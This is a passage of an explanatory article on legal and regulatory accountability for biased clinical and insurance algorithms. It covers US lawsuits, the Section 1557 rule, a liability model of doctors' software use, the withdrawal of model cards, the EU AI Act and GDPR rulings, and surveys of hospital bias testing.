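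Those dates have probably slipped. In August the plaintiffs opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change prices a regulator has accepted. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) pointed out that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The judge allowed it on 1 September. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) from that day also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps. No court has decided whether UnitedHealth did anything wrong, more than four years after Lokken's fall.

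Two similar cases are at about the same stage. In the suit against Humana, which also used nH Predict, a *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to submit expert reports on whether the case should cover a whole class of patients. Cigna is being sued over a different system, PxDx, which allegedly let its doctors reject claims in batches at about one a second. A *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case allows arguments about the class to continue until February 2027. If the allegation about PxDx is true, a named, licensed doctor was formally responsible for each refusal but could not have read the patient's file.

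### The US rule against discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded healthcare, and a final rule in the Federal Register (2024) applied it to "patient care decision support tools". These include flowcharts, equations and calculators as well as neural networks, so the rule would have covered the old kidney formula too.

The rule bars hospitals, doctors and others who take federal money from using such tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of their tools use any of these traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This second duty covers a calculator that asks for the patient's race, but may not cover a score that disadvantages Black patients because it relies on the cost of their past care. Luan, Singh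 and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, say it is unsettled how far the ban on discrimination applies to tools that don't use these traits but are less accurate for one group.

The rule holds the people who use software responsible, and covers developers only if they receive federal health funding themselves. The US health department said when it proposed the rule that providers wouldn't be liable for algorithms they hadn't developed, but might be liable for decisions they made by relying on them. The second woman's clinic would have to answer for its cut-off, but the vendor probably wouldn't for the formula.

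In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and Luan and colleagues say that the section on decision support tools was still in force in October 2026. Under a 2025 executive order, however, federal agencies are to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, the kind of bias a model is most likely to have. The government could cut off a hospital's federal funding over a biased algorithm, but at present it seems unlikely to try.

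### How liability could change a doctor's use of software

Stronger enforcement might not help the patients it is meant to protect. Luan and colleagues mathematically model what happens when a doctor can be liable for following bad advice from software that is less accurate for one group.

In their model, a doctor has to choose between two treatments, one of which is right for the patient. Before consulting the software, the doctor estimates the probability that the first treatment is the right one. If the estimate is close to 0% or 100%, the software is unlikely to change the decision and isn't worth the trouble. The doctor consults it only when the estimate lies between t and 1 − t, where

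t = (1 − a) × (1 + L) + k.

In this formula, a is the software's accuracy for the patient's group. L is the weight the doctor gives to possible liability, and k is the net cost of using the software, both measured as a share of the benefit of the right treatment. A higher t means the doctor consults the software for fewer patients. L is zero for the group the software serves better, because in the model the doctor is liable only for errors that affect the other group.

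The table uses invented numbers, with k at 0.05 and the doctor's estimates spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Patients | Accuracy (a) | Liability (L) | Doctor consults if the estimate is between | Share of patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better-served group | 90% | 0 | 15% and 85% | 70% |
| Worse-served group, no liability | 80% | 0 | 25% and 75% | 50% |
| Worse-served group, with liability | 80% | 0.5 | 35% and 65% | 30% |
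| Worse-served group, after the vendor improves the software | 87% | 0.5 | about 25% and 75% | about 50% |

Even without liability, the doctor sensibly uses the software less for the group it serves worse. Liability widens the gap from 20 points to 40, although the software is no less accurate. Patients with fairly uncertain cases lose advice that would, on average, have improved their treatment.

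The last row shows why the effect can reverse. The vendor earns a fee each time a doctor uses the software, so it loses money when doctors avoid it for some patients. More liability therefore gives the vendor more reason to improve accuracy for those patients. If liability is high enough, the vendor prefers to sell software that is equally accurate for both groups, which removes the doctor's extra risk. Under some conditions, a little liability leads doctors to use the software less for disadvantaged patients, but enough liability leads them to use it more.

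Luan and colleagues also find that a law requiring equal accuracy could leave both groups worse off. Improving accuracy for the disadvantaged group costs more because there is less data on that group, so the vendor would comply mostly by making the software less accurate for everyone else. Doctors who earn money each time they use the software might also start using it for patients who don't need it.

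This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured whether doctors behave this way. The model assumes that doctors know how accurate the software is for each group, but many don't. It also leaves out malpractice. If courts came to regard ignoring good software as negligent, doctors would have a reason to use it more. Federal enforcement is now so weak that the rule probably has little effect on anyone's decisions.

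The prediction would be worth checking, because ordinary audits would miss the behavior it describes. A doctor who openly refused to use software for Black patients would be breaking the same law that made him cautious. But if he consulted it a little less often for them, an audit of the software wouldn't show it. A hospital would have to compare how often doctors open the software for each group.

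### The end of model cards in US health records

A hospital that wants to obey the rule on decision support tools needs to know what is in its software. Since January 2025 another federal rule had helped by requiring electronic record software certified by ONC, the health department's technology office, to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it included, such as a sepsis alert. These "model cards" covered who built and paid for the tool, the patients it was intended for, the data it learned from, its known risks and how well it performed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They also had to describe what the developer had done to make the tool fair. The cards didn't make a complex model understandable, but hospitals could use them to work out what to ask about.

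The government is now withdrawing the requirement. ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all the model card requirements, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule, known as HTI-5, removed only 14 criteria. But it still cut the model cards, along with a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the expected savings from the whole rule as $1.55 billion.

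The final text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for a few amendments that start on 1 January. Vendors can still publish model cards, and a large hospital system can insist on one before it signs a contract. A small hospital has less bargaining power, but it must still make reasonable efforts to find out whether its tools use race or sex.

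### Duties and explanations in Europe

The European Union puts more of the burden on developers. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI in most medical devices as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and give users enough information to interpret its results. Hospitals must keep the system's logs and assign trained people to oversee it. A company that breaks these rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

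Few of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them, including the part AI played. But this right covers only purposes listed in the Act, which include emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare and the pricing of health insurance. A European patient with a score of 7 from ordinary diagnostic software might not be able to use it. The right wasn't delayed, but it depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, so it may be of little use until they apply.

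For now, an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may help her more. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing, and lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. The court rejected companies' argument that a score isn't a decision if a person has the final say. By the same reasoning, a clinic that refers everyone who scores 8 or more, and almost nobody else, could be making automated decisions even though a doctor signs the letters.

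In February 2025 the court ruled on what such a person can ask for. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet had to show any information it claimed was a trade secret to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

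Both rulings were about credit, and nobody can be sure how courts will apply them to a doctor who looks at a score and then examines the patient. The rulings entitle a person to an explanation of her own result, but that explanation would not reveal that the software underrates women in general.

New EU rules on compensation for defective products clearly cover software. Member states must apply them to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses or if the technology makes proof too difficult. This would help a woman whose heart attack followed a bad score. It wouldn't help someone whom the software treated unfairly but didn't injure, because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage. The European Commission also proposed a separate law on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

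### How many hospitals test for bias

Most of these rules assume that somebody in the hospital is checking the models. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested them for bias, meaning whether they worked as well for one group of patients as for another.

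Hospitals that built their own models or had more money were more likely to test the models they used. This is bad for patients, because hospitals that buy a model from elsewhere have more reason to check whether it suits the people they treat.

In a federal survey for 2024, about three-quarters of hospitals that used predictive AI said they had evaluated it for bias, which is a more encouraging figure. Some of the increase is probably real, but the surveys rely on what hospitals say about themselves. "Evaluated for bias" could mean a full audit of outcomes by race, sex and age, or only a committee's reading of the vendor's marketing material. The hospitals usually gave the job to committees, department heads or IT staff, often to several at once. Most of these people work for the organisation that bought the software, so a result that forced it to stop using the software would be inconvenient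 for them.

Testing doctors for bias appears to be even rarer. Hospitals review deaths, complaints and unusual results, but there is no similar survey of how many hospitals compare each doctor's referrals or prescriptions for men and women at equal risk.

Small hospitals with too few patients to test a model themselves could jointly pay an independent auditor to test it for all of them. Otherwise they depend on the vendor's own results. From 27 December, federal certification will no longer require the vendor to show those results.
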